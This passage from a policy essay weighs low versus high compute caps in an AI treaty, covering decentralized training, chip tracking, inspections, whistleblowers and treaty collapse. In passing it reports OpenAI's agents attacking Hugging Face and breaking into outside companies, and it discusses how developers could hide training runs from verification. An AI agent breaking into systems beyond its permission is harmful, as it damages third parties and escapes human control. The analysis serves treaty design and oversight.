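These calculations assume that the chips are all in one place, and most training does happen in a single data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that, several times a second, the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model and share it with one another. Slow connections would leave them waiting most of the time.

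Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites linked by a network. The sites typically combine their results less often than chips at a single site do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large companies can link several of their own data centres, which makes it easier to find enough electricity, and how communities can pool smaller computers over the internet. Linking large data centres does little to hide a run, because each site remains visible, so pooling smaller computers could matter more for a treaty.

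Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimated that the largest public decentralized runs over the internet used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models at the time.

In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* what they called the largest such run so far. About twenty participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb for training compute, gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

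The model scored 67.1 per cent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. It did slightly worse on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, suggests that people would have enjoyed using the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that a company later trained a model with 100 billion parameters over the internet at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. The company stopped after two days to save money, having processed a thousandth as many tokens as were used to train Covenant-72B. These are the developer's own figures, and they show that the system ran but not that it could produce a useful model.

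Epoch AI calculated that internet-based training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen so soon, because small developers would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulation project Folding@home, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

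For a treaty, how close a training run comes to the cap matters more than how close it comes to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute that a cap of 10^24 would allow, but only one two-thousandth of what a cap of 10^27 would. Researchers think distributed training, though less efficient, could weaken rules based on cluster size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that physical signs of frontier training could become undetectable within a decade.

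All of these were public projects. Covenant-72B let anyone join, so an inspector could have taken part. A secret project could not advertise for chips or volunteers and would have to buy or borrow everything it needed without attracting attention. The growth of public runs is therefore a better guide to what is technically possible than to what somebody could hide.

### What would expose a hidden run

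*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to spot, a training run can be split across many sites, and chips come from a narrow supply chain. Governments would start with owners' declarations, send inspectors to count the chips, and then keep those chips under observation. The starting count is the weakest part. Smuggling under the American export controls has already left many chips out of official records, and a treaty would start with the same gap.

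*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could point to undeclared sites. Inspectors could also ask whether a company's stated use of its chips makes sense. For example, a company claiming to use a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations would look suspicious.

Financial records would be more useful for detecting large projects than small ones. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the 290,000 chips for a 100-day run of 10^27 operations would cost nearly $9 billion, which is hard to hide in a company's accounts. The 290 chips for a 100-day run of 10^24 operations would cost less than $9 million. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include financial intelligence, while seven include on-site inspectors.

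Inspections can settle suspicions raised by other evidence, such as satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats these images as an independent check where permits and company announcements are incomplete. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China could demand to see a particular building or choose sites at random.

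*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that governments may find such visits intrusive. It accepts that no single method is foolproof but expects several together to cover one another's weaknesses. If three methods each independently missed half of all hidden sites, only one site in eight would escape all three. But a government running a secret project could obstruct several methods at once by closing its airspace and refusing to release electricity records, so combining methods would help less than this calculation suggests. Open obstruction would itself be a warning sign, though, and other parties could treat it as a breach.

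The number of inspections needed is partly a political question. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many a nuclear test ban required. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, each government's figure reflected how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, and neither figure came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Negotiators of a compute cap would similarly have to choose between intrusive inspections and exempting training runs that fit in small sites.

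Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the verification methods they examined would take years to develop. Physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely more on visits and cameras. They rate whistleblower programmes and interviews, which both have strong precedents, as likely to be effective.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also relies on whistleblowers. MIRI closed a gap in its draft's rules on which chips owners must register. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run at frontier scale and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. Such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. MIRI thinks no organiser could be sure that all the technicians would keep quiet.

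The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and the post summarises a report that MIRI had not yet released. The estimate is also for frontier-scale training. A run just above 10^24 would involve far fewer sites and technicians, so the argument is much weaker for a low cap.

### Who would have to keep the secret

The detection limits show who could break the cap without being seen, but little about who would want to. Most organisations with 290 chips use them for research or ordinary business and would gain nothing from an illegal run. Even an AI company would find it hard to profit from a secret model, because customers and rivals might notice abilities that a legal model should not have. A secret run would be more useful to an army or intelligence service, or to a developer that expected the treaty to collapse and wanted a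 head start.

The staff's motives also matter. Suppose everyone who knows about a hidden run is equally likely to report it in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one person reports it then depends on how many people know and how willing they are to report it.

| Chance that each person reports | Chance of a report if 50 people know | Chance of a report if 500 people know |
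|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 39 per cent | 99 per cent |

Making each person ten times as willing to report hidden training has the same effect on the chance of a report as letting ten times as many people into the secret. A low cap could reduce both the number of people who know and their willingness to report. It can be broken at a small site, which needs fewer staff, and staff who think the cap is pointless are less likely to report a breach. Some AI employees already think this of compute thresholds. A high cap that staff believe in would be much harder to break unnoticed.

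The table probably overstates the danger to a careful organiser, because managers would choose recruits who shared their view of the cap, and people who disagreed would tend to refuse or leave. Those who refused would still pose some risk, because they would know about the illegal project.

The historical evidence is mixed. Journalists and a German politician helped expose Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s, but Soviet whaling fleets falsified their catches for three decades, although large numbers of crew and officials must have known. Few Soviet citizens could safely have told a foreign inspector. A whistleblower programme would work best where employees can reach inspectors without their employer or government finding out, and can leave the country afterwards if they have to.

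The small number of people with the right skills may also limit secret projects. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and many people in the field believe that only a few hundred are critical to frontier progress. The MIRI researcher guessed that if the top 500 stopped work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. A group that small could be tracked through the interviews and embedded auditors in MIRI's plan. American nuclear regulators already embed two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

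This would do less to protect a low cap, because a run slightly above 10^24 needs no new ideas. Developers had trained at least 50 models of that size by mid-2025, so too many people know how to do it for anyone to watch them all. MIRI also expects research to become harder to check if AI systems take over much of the work, and a secret project would then need fewer people.

A developer that hides a training run from its own government has to worry about its staff, its suppliers, its bank and the police. A government that breaks the cap can instruct suppliers, banks and the police to cooperate, and can punish staff who talk. It would still need engineers, who would be harder to find in a country where most engineers thought the cap protected them.

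## Is an evaded low cap less safe than a higher cap that holds?

Developers have more reason to break a low cap than a high one, and they need fewer chips to do it. Even so, a strict cap that some developers break may be safer than a moderate one that everyone obeys, though some critics conclude the opposite. If a few developers secretly exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the world's largest training run may still be smaller than the runs that a 10^26 cap would permit. Nobody has measured how dangerous a run of a given size is, so the comparison below uses invented figures.

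### A worked comparison

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe depends on the largest training run anyone does. The chance is 0.1 per cent if that run is 10^24 FLOP, 0.5 per cent at 10^25, 2 per cent at 10^26, and 20 per cent with no cap. If everyone obeyed, a 10^24 cap would carry one-twentieth of the risk of a 10^26 cap.

If a developer breaks the low cap with a hidden run of 10^25, the risk rises to 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the risk under the higher cap. A hidden run of 10^26 would make the two risks equal. So if evaders stay at or below the higher cap, and a hidden run is no more dangerous than an open one of the same size, the evaded low cap is at least as safe. The low cap's advantage grows if each run carries a separate risk, because the higher cap would let many developers train at 10^26. Five such runs at 2 per cent each would carry a total risk of almost 10 per cent.

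A higher cap that holds can be safer than an evaded low cap only if evaders train beyond the higher cap, if hidden training is much more dangerous than open training, or if the low cap makes the whole treaty collapse.

Suppose a 10^24 cap has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a hidden 10^25 run, and secrecy doubles that run's risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent when the cap holds, the low cap's overall risk is 0.55 per cent, which is lower than the 2 per cent risk of a 10^26 cap that everyone obeys.

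The low cap can be the riskier of the two if it might collapse. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing and leaving no cap, while the higher cap has a 2 per cent chance. The low cap's risk is then 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.4 per cent, and the higher cap's is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 20, or 2.4 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the two caps are equally risky when the low cap's chance of collapse is about 9 per cent.

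| Assumptions | Risk with a 10^24 cap | Risk with a 10^26 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone obeys | 0.1% | 2% |
| Low cap has a 50% chance of a hidden 10^25 run, twice as dangerous as an open one | 0.55% | 2% |
| The same, with a 30% chance that the low cap collapses and 2% that the higher one does | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| The same, but a 10^26 run already carries a 15% risk | 6.4% | 15.1% |

In the last row, runs become dangerous at less compute than was assumed in setting the higher cap, and the low cap again has the lower total risk. If the risk of an open 10^25 run were also ten times higher, at 5 per cent, the low cap's total would rise to 9.5 per cent but would still be lower.

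### Would evaders go beyond the higher cap?

In the earlier example of ten developers facing a flat penalty, every developer that broke the cap trained at 10^27 FLOP, because the fine was the same for a run of any size. Suppose an open run at 10^27 FLOP carries a 6 per cent risk and a hidden one 12 per cent. Leaving collapse aside, a 16 per cent chance of a hidden run of that size would make the low cap as risky as a 10^26 cap that everyone obeyed.

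Some of those evaders would break the higher cap too. If the chance of a hidden 10^27 run under the higher cap were 10 per cent, its risk would be 3 per cent, and the low cap would be riskier only if it raised that chance above about 24 per cent. To do that, the low cap would have to drive many more developers, who would have been content with 10^26, to very large secret runs.

A 10^27 run is hard to hide because it needs a hundred times as many chips as a 10^25 run of the same length. The smaller run could fit in a building that satellites would miss. An evader who wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to stay small, even if the penalty gives it no reason to.

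A small hidden run may give little advantage. Scher and colleagues' draft would leave existing models in use, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the largest training runs had reached roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. A leading developer that secretly trained at 10^25 would probably get a worse model than the ones it could legally keep using. To gain an advantage, it would need a larger run or a better training method. A country or company without access to frontier models would gain more from a small run, but it would mostly be reproducing abilities that others already had.

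Small-scale evasion of a low cap might do little harm in the first years, but it would become more dangerous as training methods improved. If training efficiency kept improving at its historical rate of threefold a year, a hidden run of 10^25 operations would match today's 10^27 runs after about four years.

### Is hidden training more dangerous than open training?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that secrecy makes AI development much more dangerous. His April 2025 essay for the project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, describes a scenario in which a company builds a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task and hides it from the public for months. Only a few dozen people would be assessing its safety, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to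 take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system with unintended goals that those in charge wrongly believe is safe.

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish their safety cases, which are written arguments that their systems are not a danger to the public, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models they use internally. He estimates that such openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking a company's safety case. He once thought openness would only make rivals race harder, but he now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway.

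Kokotajlo was writing about companies that hide lawful work, possibly with their government's help. A developer hiding an illegal run also could not hire outside testers, consult other laboratories or warn anyone after an accident without exposing itself. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the owner of an illegal model would have had a strong reason to keep such an attack secret.

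Fear of discovery would also discourage safety testing. If a hidden project has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month, as in the earlier illustration, then three extra months of testing add a 14 per cent chance of being caught.

Two accidents in biological research show why secrecy makes an accident harder to contain, though they cannot show how much it raises the risk. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The plant's work breached the Biological Weapons Convention, and the government blamed contaminated meat until 1992. Open laboratories have accidents too. In 1978, a photographer who worked in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory caught the disease and died. But British health officials knew what they were dealing with and quickly traced and vaccinated her contacts.

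Some effects of secrecy would reduce the danger. A hidden model could not have millions of users, so fewer people could misuse it. Its owner would guard it closely and fear any accident that might reveal it. The developer of a hidden run of 10^25 operations could also draw on published experience from the many open runs of that size that came before it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a rough way to estimate the difference. Gan, an economist, models two countries developing AI able to surpass the best human experts. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe. A year of research at the leader's normal rate cuts that chance to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. Gan assumes the rival learns half as fast.

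If a hidden project also learned at half the normal rate, its training would be about 1.7 times as dangerous as an open project's after one year, 2.8 times after two and nearly 8 times after four. The twofold figure is reasonable for the first year or two, but secrecy could matter much more if a project stayed hidden for longer. In the worked comparison, with an even chance of a hidden 10^25 run and no collapse, the hidden run would have to be about 8 times as dangerous as an open one for the low cap to be riskier. Gan's parameters describe a scenario and are not estimates. A hidden project could also read published safety research, which would narrow the gap.

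### Who obeys, and who does not

A weakly enforced cap might restrain cautious developers more than reckless ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 summary of a debate among people who thought AI dangerous, noted that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. The MIRI Technical Governance Team agrees that when only some countries take part, the cautious slow down while the reckless race ahead.

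A developer that considers the danger exaggerated will be more willing to break a cap and will also see less need for precautions. But developers may evade for other reasons. In the economic models, the developers that comply are those that lose least by complying, whether or not they are careful. A developer might also take the danger seriously but believe that it starts only at 10^27 FLOP.

Even if only careful developers obey the cap, it can still reduce risk, because each one that stops training removes the risk from its own project. Suppose a careful developer's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 30 per cent chance. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37 per cent. If the careful developer stops, it falls to 30 per cent.

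The result is different if the first project to succeed ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to defend against it. Suppose the careful developer, whose project carries a 10 per cent risk, has a 60 per cent chance of finishing before the careless one, whose project carries a 30 per cent risk. If both go ahead, the overall risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30, or 18 per cent. If the careful developer stops, the careless one finishes first and the risk is 30 per cent. So whether a careful developer does harm by obeying the cap depends on whether its project could protect the world from a careless one.

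Gan's main results rest on what Gan calls an assumption rather than a finding. The leading country starts six months ahead, and if it stopped, a rival at full speed would need 12 months to catch up. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause reduces this to 27 per cent if both countries pause and 29 per cent if only the leader does. Pausing alone is therefore almost as safe as pausing together, provided the leader restarts before the rival catches up.

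Other kinds of one-sided restraint do much worse in the same model. One rule keeps the leader's monthly risk below a ceiling, and another makes its researchers use older AI models. Each lowers the risk from the leader's own work, but if the rival keeps racing, the ceiling raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, and the use of older models raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader near the end of the race, when systems are most dangerous, and the less careful rival catches up.

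A low cap that bound only careful countries for several years would let the others overtake them, so the result for a 12-month pause gives little support for such a cap. The MIRI team relies on control of the chip supply to hold the others back, but reckless countries need far fewer chips to break a low cap than a higher one.

### What would follow if a cap collapsed?

In the worked comparison, collapse of the agreement accounts for 6 of the low cap's 6.4 percentage points of risk. Evasion could lead to collapse if governments stopped trusting that others were complying. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

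Evasion would not always end the agreement. At the 80 per cent risk in Gan's scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating at the start of a pause would rather keep waiting than resume the race. But the rival could foresee this and would have less to fear from cheating.

Treaties also end for reasons other than cheating and strictness. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by Kokotajlo's group for the United States and China to jointly control AI development. The article considers the agreement's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and gives two precedents. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Neither ended because a party found the limits too strict. Russia suspended its treaty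 during its war in Ukraine, and President Trump left the Iran deal because he thought it too weak.

States have agreed to new limits after earlier ones failed. The International Whaling Commission banned all commercial whaling after decades of badly kept quotas. Governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty about thirty years after the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s had broken down. But a replacement for a failed compute cap would be little use if it took decades and AI became dangerous within a few years.

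A treaty can also be useful after it is broken. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and Astral Codex Ten gave the Kellogg–Briand Pact as an example. Its signatories renounced war as a tool of national policy in 1928, and many of them were at war eleven years later. But after the war, the Nuremberg tribunal relied on the pact when it convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war. A failed compute cap could similarly leave trained inspectors and a chip registry for the next agreement to use.

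The world might be worse off after a cap collapses than if it had never had one. Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought that an indefinite pause would either need ever harsher international pressure or end abruptly. An abrupt end would bring the sudden jump in usable hardware that Belrose feared. If that jump doubled the risk after a collapse from 20 to 40 per cent, the low cap's total risk in the worked comparison would rise from 6.4 to 12.4 per cent.

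However, safety research done before a cap collapses might make the race that follows less dangerous. Gan's 12-month pause ends with both countries resuming at full speed, but still reduces the risk to about a third of what it would otherwise be. By that reasoning, a cap that lasted five years and then failed would be much better than none. Scher and colleagues would prefer a pause of decades. They accept that one of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would not be enough.

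### Would the higher cap hold better?

In the worked comparison, the low cap has a 30 per cent chance of collapse and the higher cap 2 per cent. Some difference is likely, because developers give up less by obeying a higher cap and would find it harder to break secretly. The minimum-wage evidence also supports this.

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring could decide whether an agreement survives. Both countries keep acquiring chips during a pause, so the later a secret project began, the faster it could catch up with the leader. A project begun at the start of the pause would need 12 months, one begun after a year 8.6 months, and one begun after two years 5.7 months. This shrinking warning time means the countries must monitor more intensively to deter cheating. In the main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

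In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement viable for about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the countries from agreeing at all. Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. Gan also does not compare caps of different sizes. But if a lower cap made monitoring much more expensive because inspectors had to visit thousands of small sites, the model implies that the agreement would fail sooner.

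Still, a 2 per cent chance of collapse looks too optimistic for a cap of 10^26, which is also far below the current frontier. If the largest runs were about 6 × 10^26 at the end of 2025 and have kept growing about fivefold a year, as they had been recently, they are now near 3 × 10^27. Leading developers would then have to cut their largest runs by a factor of about thirty to meet a 10^26 cap and about three thousand to meet a 10^24 cap. Both would be deep treaties in Downs and colleagues' sense, and companies would lobby hard against either.

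Raising the cap a hundredfold would not win over Trump or Sacks, whose objections apply to a cap at any level, but it might matter to the officials and companies that had to live under the treaty.

The higher cap would also have to fall over time. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the authorities would need to cut a 10^26 cap to about 4 × 10^24 after three years, and to 10^24 after a little over four, to keep the permitted capability the same. Each cut would require a new decision by governments that had grown used to the old limit. If they refused, the models allowed under the cap would become more dangerous. Restrictions on research into training methods could slow this, but they are among the most contentious parts of the MIRI draft.

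A 10^26 cap might therefore have a 10 per cent chance of collapse instead of 2 per cent. Its risk would then be 3.8 per cent, and the low cap would be safer as long as its own chance of collapse was below about 17 per cent.

### The case for a low cap that leaks

Supporters of a low cap can argue that it succeeds if it delays dangerous AI, even if some people break it. An evader limited to what it can hide has fewer chips and staff than an open developer, and cannot easily raise money from investors. If hidden runs stayed around 10^25 FLOP, it would take about four years of algorithmic progress for them to match today's largest runs, and longer if the treaty slowed that progress.

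In its plan, the AI Futures Project makes the more ambitious estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of all AI chips. Its forecasters then assume that China secretly uses the other 1.5 per cent to develop the most dangerous military AI it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that this hidden project would need more than a decade to reach runaway improvement and a decisive strategic advantage.

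This supports the idea that evasion buys time, with two qualifications. First, the estimate is for a complete programme of research, which is much harder than one illegal run. Second, 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted is about 300,000. A project that controlled them all could train a 10^27 FLOP model in about 100 days, though it would probably have to spread the chips over several sites.

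The other qualification is that the AI Futures Project's plan has the United States and China raise their permitted capabilities together, which keeps legal AI ahead of the hidden project for years. Under a fixed low cap, legal developers would not advance, and a hidden project of the same size would overtake them sooner. Existing frontier models would provide some protection at first, but they would not improve much.

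Extra time also has to be useful for safety research. Gan's calculations treat a month of this research as equally productive at every level of AI capability. The model allows productivity to vary, but Gan has no data to show how it varies. If Belrose is right that researchers learn mainly by working with stronger models, a pause would gain much less than Gan calculates.

Gan's results also depend heavily on what ends the danger. After a two-year pause by both countries, the chance of a catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other's programme. It is 79 per cent if both countries must complete their programmes and the follower still learns about safety at half the leader's rate. A long pause is therefore very valuable under the first assumption and almost worthless under the second. This helps explain why people who agree that a cap would delay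 AI can still disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile.

### The case for a higher cap that holds

Supporters of a higher cap can accept that small hidden runs do little harm and still prefer it, because they worry more about losing the whole system of inspections, chip tracking and legal duties. A low cap would expose that system to constant evasion and political opposition, perhaps for many years before anyone trained a dangerous model. A government that left would remove protection against the largest runs as well as the small ones. A 10^26 cap would put that protection at less risk.

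The higher cap would also let safety researchers study more capable models openly, which matters most if Belrose is right. Fewer developers would think it worth breaking the rules, so fewer careful developers would be at a disadvantage to careless rivals.

Delay has other dangers too. Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but the chance of death or severe decline within a century without advanced AI at more than 50 per cent, mainly because of engineered diseases and failing institutions. These are one writer's guesses, but they suggest that a very long pause would not necessarily be safe, even if everyone obeyed it. The post did not treat them as a reason to race, since short, carefully timed pauses might make AI much safer with little downside.

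The weakness of the case for a higher cap is that it assumes the cap would still be below the dangerous level of compute. A low cap leaves more room for error in estimating that level, including for faster algorithmic progress, which might make a high cap unsafe.

### Which estimates divide the two sides

The table changes one assumption of the worked comparison at a time. In each row, the low cap is safer than the higher cap only if its chance of collapse is below the figure shown.

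| Change to the worked comparison | Low cap's chance of collapse at which the two are equally risky |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Hidden runs are four times as dangerous as open ones, instead of twice | 7% |
| Collapse brings a 40% risk, because stored-up hardware comes into use at once | 6% |
| Collapse brings a 10% risk, because safety research has advanced first | 17% |
| The higher cap has a 10% chance of collapse, instead of 2% | 17% |
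| A 10^26 run already carries a 15% risk | 75% |

Doubling the danger of hidden training lowers the break-even point only from 9 to 7 per cent, because even a dangerous hidden run adds much less risk than a collapse. The danger of a 10^26 run has by far the largest effect.

Nobody can be certain which value is right, so a government would have to weigh each by how likely it is. Suppose again that the low cap has a 30 per cent chance of collapse and the higher cap 2 per cent. If there is a one-in-three chance that a 10^26 run carries a 15 per cent risk, and it otherwise carries a 2 per cent risk, the two caps are about equally risky. A government that thinks the 15 per cent figure has more than a one-in-three chance of being right should choose the low cap, despite its greater chance of collapse.

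Developers have already trained models above 10^26 FLOP without a catastrophe, which is evidence that runs of this size were not very dangerous with 2025 methods. But Gan's model and the historical trend both imply that the same compute will produce more capable AI later. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a 10^26 FLOP run in late 2028 would match a run of about 10^27 FLOP today. A 10^26 FLOP cap therefore looks much safer for the next year or two than as a fixed limit for a decade.

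## Can a strict cap be designed so that states and developers keep to it?

In the comparison of a low cap with a higher one, the low cap's chance of collapse mattered more than the small hidden training runs it might provoke. A government that wanted a low cap would therefore need ways to keep states and developers from abandoning it. They might abandon it because compliance costs too much, because they do not believe the danger begins at the cap, or because they expect rivals to cheat. Each remedy researchers have proposed addresses only some of these causes. No AI treaty has tried any of them, so the evidence comes from agreements on trade, weapons and the environment.

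### Entry in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage route to their treaty, presenting it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese heads of state would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Next, the two governments would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual accounts of their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage they would negotiate the cap and test ways to check what chips are doing. The cap would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages would be for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it.

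Staging mainly addresses fear of rivals, because each government could compare the other's disclosures with its own intelligence for some time before giving up anything important. The dialogue and the incident channel that the two governments set up in September 2026 already resemble parts of the second stage.

Early steps do not guarantee later ones, though. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those to 150 kilotons, but that treaty did not enter into force until 1990, and the 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force.

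A slow approach also gives cheats time to prepare. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) warned that a government which knew inspectors would round up its chips in a year might build a secret data centre first. This is a bigger problem for a low cap, because breaking it takes far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to estimate the size and location of other countries' chip clusters before the treaty takes effect.

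Staging does little to reduce the burden of a cap. In the MIRI scenario, the law goes from no limit to a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a single step, so a developer that finds the cap intolerable only gets a longer warning.

### Conditions for raising the cap

A government that doubts the danger might accept a low cap if it knew what evidence would lead to a higher one. MIRI's conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of successful alignment research, and may also include an expert consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave the details open. Finke found that none of the eight earlier treaties he reviewed defined when its purpose would be achieved.

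Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here from most to least important. Accuracy means that governments can meet the condition only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. Preservation of sovereignty means that the condition leaves a way out for a government that changes its mind. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether governments have met the condition. Precedent means that similar conditions have worked before. The table gives his grades. "Preparedness" is his term for safety research together with society's ability to cope with the effects of AI.

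| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
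| Conditions to be decided later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke expects governments that fear AI less to care more about the other three criteria. Governments that think a cap is too strict would therefore tend to prefer a time limit or a later decision, while worried governments would insist on real progress in preparedness.

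Progress on safety is also hard to judge. Finke cites a study in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. A government that had raised its cap because of the first result would have acted too early.

His own recommendation combines several of the conditions. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This limits what a sceptical government commits itself to. But developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend five years stockpiling chips while training methods improved.

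Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, disagreement would keep the cap in place. Relaxing it permanently would take the consent of every member of the executive council, so either the United States or China could block the change. All parties could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but the council could ignore them. A sceptical government therefore has more reason to sign Finke's treaty, and a worried one has more reason to sign MIRI's. As a possible compromise, Finke suggests that the parties name a smaller group of states whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

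### A pause that waits for warning signs

In 2024 *Time* published a proposal by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, for countries including at least the United States and China to promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) developed this into a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, and auditors would check the developer's security and management. The Existential Risk Observatory describes the treaty as a plan to pause AI when the institutes judge its risks unacceptable.

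The treaty's threshold therefore triggers inspections but does not forbid anything by itself. Scholefield and colleagues leave its level to the institutes. A developer convinced that a run of 10^27 FLOP is safe could go ahead under supervision and would have to stop only if the evidence suggested otherwise. This makes the treaty attractive to people who doubt the danger. The treaty also resembles the pause that nearly all the experts in the earlier survey supported.

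However, the tests may not settle the argument. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that passes a test of some dangerous ability may not be dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. A sceptical government could use this to dispute almost any alarm. Righetti recommends tests that would convince doubters, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts to build a bioweapon.

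Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe, though they admit that nobody can yet do this fully. Doubtful cases would therefore be stopped, whereas they would go ahead if the institutes had to prove danger. Stopping them would make the treaty nearly as unpopular with sceptics as a low cap.

Fear of rivals also remains. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in their own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, and each side would have to trust the other's verdicts.

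The greatest danger is that the pause comes too late. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year while training methods have improved threefold a year, so effective computing power has grown about fifteenfold a year. If governments needed six months to halt training after a warning, effective computing power would grow almost fourfold in that time. The warning signs would therefore have to appear when developers were at about a quarter of the dangerous level, and a single advance as large as the transformer would use up that margin.

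Warnings do not always lead to action. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, the American government agreed to a dialogue with China and a voluntary pact with developers, but not to any limit on training. Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may act only after seeing concrete harm, and want the law to require companies to report incidents so that the evidence reaches governments sooner.

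### Supervised training above the cap

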